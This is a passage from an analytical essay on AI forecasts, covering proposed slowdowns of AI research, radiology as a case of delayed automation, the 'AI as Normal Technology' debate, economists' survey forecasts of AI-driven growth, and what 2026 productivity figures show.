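The six-week delay has a small estimated effect because it postpones one training run while other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly.

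In the earlier arithmetic, with a first doubling of 12 months and q at 0.8, the tenth doubling takes 1.6 months. Adding a three-month wait to every doubling makes the first one 25% longer but nearly triples the tenth. It also limits progress to four doublings a year, however good the AI becomes. A company could weaken the rule by calling each new model a minor update, but Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement.

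The AI 2027 team proposed a much longer delay in July 2026, postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because America's lead over China is too short for America to slow down safely alone. Companies could also bring the date forward by training AI specifically to choose experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that laboratories may not yet be doing this.

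The AI Futures Project is in much the same position as President Kennedy when he warned about nuclear proliferation. It forecasts an early take-off and campaigns to prevent one. If governments agree to a slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040, Kokotajlo's forecast will look far too early and Erdil's median for full automation will look excellent, even if Kokotajlo was right about the feedback loop. To score them fairly, we would need forecasts made now both with and without a slowdown, and we could check only the ones for whichever case occurred.

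## AI in the economy: whether its effects will lag as earlier ones did

Even if AI starts to speed up its own improvement, hospitals, banks and law firms will have to change how they work before it transforms the economy. Radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans, is a well-known test of how long that takes. It looked easy to automate because scans are already digital and much of the work is recognising patterns.

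### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten.

The United States now has more radiologists than it had then. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number in practice rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population. The number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

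These counts are a poor measure of demand, because radiologists train for five or six years and the number of training places is limited. Pay is a better measure. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at $571,000 and describes a shortage, with about a fifth of advertised jobs open for more than 60 days.

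Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That narrower forecast did fairly well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them spot cancers.

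Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

A radiologist still read every scan, so this trial can't show whether AI could read them alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, a difference within the margin of error. On this one task, AI had roughly matched radiologists within the ten years Hinton allowed.

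His advice about training was much worse than his forecast about images. If American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would by now have lost about five classes of more than 1,100 radiologists each. That is around 14% of the profession, and there is already a shortage of radiologists.

### How AI can do a task while the job remains

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. The share of time spent reading scans is probably higher for the many radiologists who now work remotely.

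Suppose a department has 100 radiologists who spend 36% of their time reading scans, and AI cuts reading time by 44%. That saves about 16% of their time, so 84 people could do the same work. But if doctors order 25% more scans and the other duties grow in proportion, the department needs 105 people (84 × 1.25). Caseloads did rise by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Even if AI did all the reading, the department would need 64 people for the original number of scans and 80 after the 25% increase.

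Making scans cheaper and faster can increase demand for them. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital this raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. When extra demand outweighs the savings from greater efficiency, economists call this the Jevons paradox. AI doesn't account for all the recent growth in scans, because the population has also aged.

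Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and Mousa reports that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. If he is right, a change in the rules could shrink the profession quickly. But there is reason for caution, because a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital where it hasn't been tested.

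### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation (turning inventions into products) and diffusion, which he splits into two stages.

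| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making a capable model reliable | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, and safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

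Progress at one stage doesn't necessarily speed up the next. For example, an AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan notes that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would have risen by about 0.1–0.9%.

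Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their argument later in 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to have profound effects, and by "normal" they don't mean trivial or predictable. They expect those effects to come slowly even if AI advances rapidly. Their argument therefore doesn't assume that AI progress will stall, and they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

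They also doubt that AI could remove these obstacles by improving itself, because many of them are outside the AI. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, though its drawbacks are obvious. AI also often speeds up steps that were not holding the work back, or helps both sides of a contest. If opposing law firms both use AI to write longer briefs, neither client gains much.

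The guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a new capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels faster than earlier changes. Families started using the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and websites multiplied, but new AI features reach everyone at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

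They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. They won't describe the world of 2035, because they think it depends on choices people have yet to make. This is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Their most definite forecast is that 2027 will look much like 2025.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Electric motors required power stations, wires and often new buildings, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that easy access removes one obstacle but think it speeds up diffusion only slightly.

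The history of electricity partly supports the critics, because American factories seem to have become more productive soon after they electrified. Easier access to AI could shorten the wait considerably if firms also benefit soon after adopting it, but much less if most of the delay comes from reorganising the work.

AI may also do some of that reorganising. A firm that adopts it has to connect it to old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff, and much of this is writing and programming. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that turning a model into a reliable product takes a lot of human engineering. The reply says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. But programming is a favourable case, because programmers can test new code at once and don't need a regulator's permission. An AI could draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but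 insurers would still have to agree to cover them.

Adoption has also been fast by some measures. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while only 20% had adopted personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were far more expensive and that many people use AI only occasionally. Both objections are fair, but AI's low cost is also a reason to expect it to spread faster.

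The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its main argument is that slow institutions don't limit the eventual size of the change. Unlike earlier tools, which helped people think, AI may do the thinking itself, and cheap AI and capable robots together could leave people with few jobs to move into. A long delay would therefore not show that AI is like electricity in other ways.

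### What economists forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since tried to separate forecasts of AI from forecasts of its economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

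Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI in 2030:

- slow: AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day
- moderate: it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can
- rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks

The scenarios described only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Although they gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61% chance, their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%.

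| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another. Their medians for 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

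0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

per cent. The surprising part is how little growth they expect even from AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

They most often explained this by slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. A delay is a good explanation for the forecast of 3.3% in the late 2020s, but a weaker one for 3.5% in the late 2040s, because firms would by then have had more than 15 years to adapt to the AI of 2030. An economist who defends the later figure has to expect either a delay as long as electricity's or lasting obstacles.

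Growth of 3.5% would still be a large change, making the economy 25% larger by 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. They also think that in the rapid scenario the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, so those still working would have to produce much more. Their median forecast for growth in output per hour is 4.0% a year, compared with 2.8% during the computer boom. But they were very unsure, with a typical 80% range for economic growth of 1% to 7%.

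Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those contacted, but weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. The survey's prominent display of past growth rates is a more serious concern, because it may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

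Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collects published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, from a model by Epoch AI. (Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally expect growth like that in the next ten years.)

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, and that automating them would save 27% of their labour costs. Labour makes up about 57% of total costs, so the gain over the decade is

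0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence differently, and their median estimate was 0.68 points every year, almost ten times as much.

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". The published estimates fit this fairly well. Acemoglu estimates that AI will take over less than 5% of tasks in a decade, while the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do everything within 20 years and get growth of about 18% a year. But some assumptions are about both AI and economics. The share of tasks worth automating depends on how good AI is, and also on wages, regulation and the cost of changing a business.

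Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a variance decomposition. They combined the economists' probability distributions for growth in 2025–2029 and split the total variance, a measure of how spread out the values are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
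| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about economics accounts for more than 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI does.

Economists disagree about the chance of rapid AI progress, but this explains little of the difference in their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. The middle half of them put the chance between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. Their forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario differ far more. The middle half range from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

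The method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of estimates between 17% and 60%. Since growth is 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario, that range could change expected growth by about 0.26 points. But the middle half of growth forecasts spans 0.8 points within the moderate scenario alone, so the conclusion probably still holds. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different kinds of AI from the same scenario.

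Both conclusions can be right, because they describe different groups. The survey included few people with the most extreme expectations of AI, which produce the highest published estimates. Still, the gap between Korinek and Suh's 18% and the surveyed economists' 3.5% is too large to be explained only by the somewhat less capable AI assumed in the survey's rapid scenario. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than this survey's participants had, but made much the same economic forecasts. New benchmark records are therefore unlikely to settle the argument among economists.

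### What the figures for 2026 can show

Labour productivity is the broadest measure of AI's effect on the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That growth is faster than in the decade after 2005 but slower than in the computer boom. The figure reflects everything that affects productivity, including recessions and new machinery, so it can't show how much of the growth is due to AI.

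A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is rising gradually. That count includes firms that use AI only a little. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. If those daily users saved 5% of their working time and everyone else saved nothing, output per hour would rise by 0.8%. Spread over three years, the gain would be less than 0.3 points a year, small enough for ordinary fluctuations to hide.

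A technology can be widely adopted without bringing any benefit, so adoption figures alone can mislead. In the 1990s companies sold an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Mousa reports that Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that those using the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

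Profits are a more direct but imperfect sign of benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. That share doesn't show how large the effect was. It can also miss real gains, because if companies all become more efficient, they may have to cut their prices, and the benefit then goes to their customers.

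Weak totals like these would appear at this stage whether AI's effects are small or just late. Suppose one economist expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points to productivity growth every year, and another expects it to eventually raise productivity by 15% along an S-curve, with half of the gain in place by 2032. If the curve's speed, k, is 0.5, the gain in each year is as follows.

| Addition to productivity growth | 2026 | 2030 | 2032 |
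|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 0.07 points | 0.07 points | 0.07 points |
| Large effect that comes late | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |

The difference of less than 0.3 points in 2026 is too small to detect in one year's figures, but by 2030 it would be easy to detect. The productivity J-curve could delay detection, since firms that are reorganising look less productive than they are. The 2026 figures are evidence against the expectation that AI would already have transformed the whole economy, and so far they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for 2027.

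AI may affect some groups before its effects show in economy-wide figures. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. But Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark that was unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

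The economists in the survey expect output per hour to grow by 2.0% a year over the five years to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.5% if moderate and 3.2% if rapid. These forecasts can help to settle whether AI's effects will lag. If progress is rapid but output per hour grows by only 2% a year, their forecast will have been too high for those years, possibly because the gains are taking longer to arrive than they expected.

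Comparing industries could provide evidence sooner. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI. If their productivity grows no faster over the next few years than that of similar industries that use little AI, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation for weak results. Those who still expect a large effect would then have to argue that firms need many years after adopting AI to learn how to use it.
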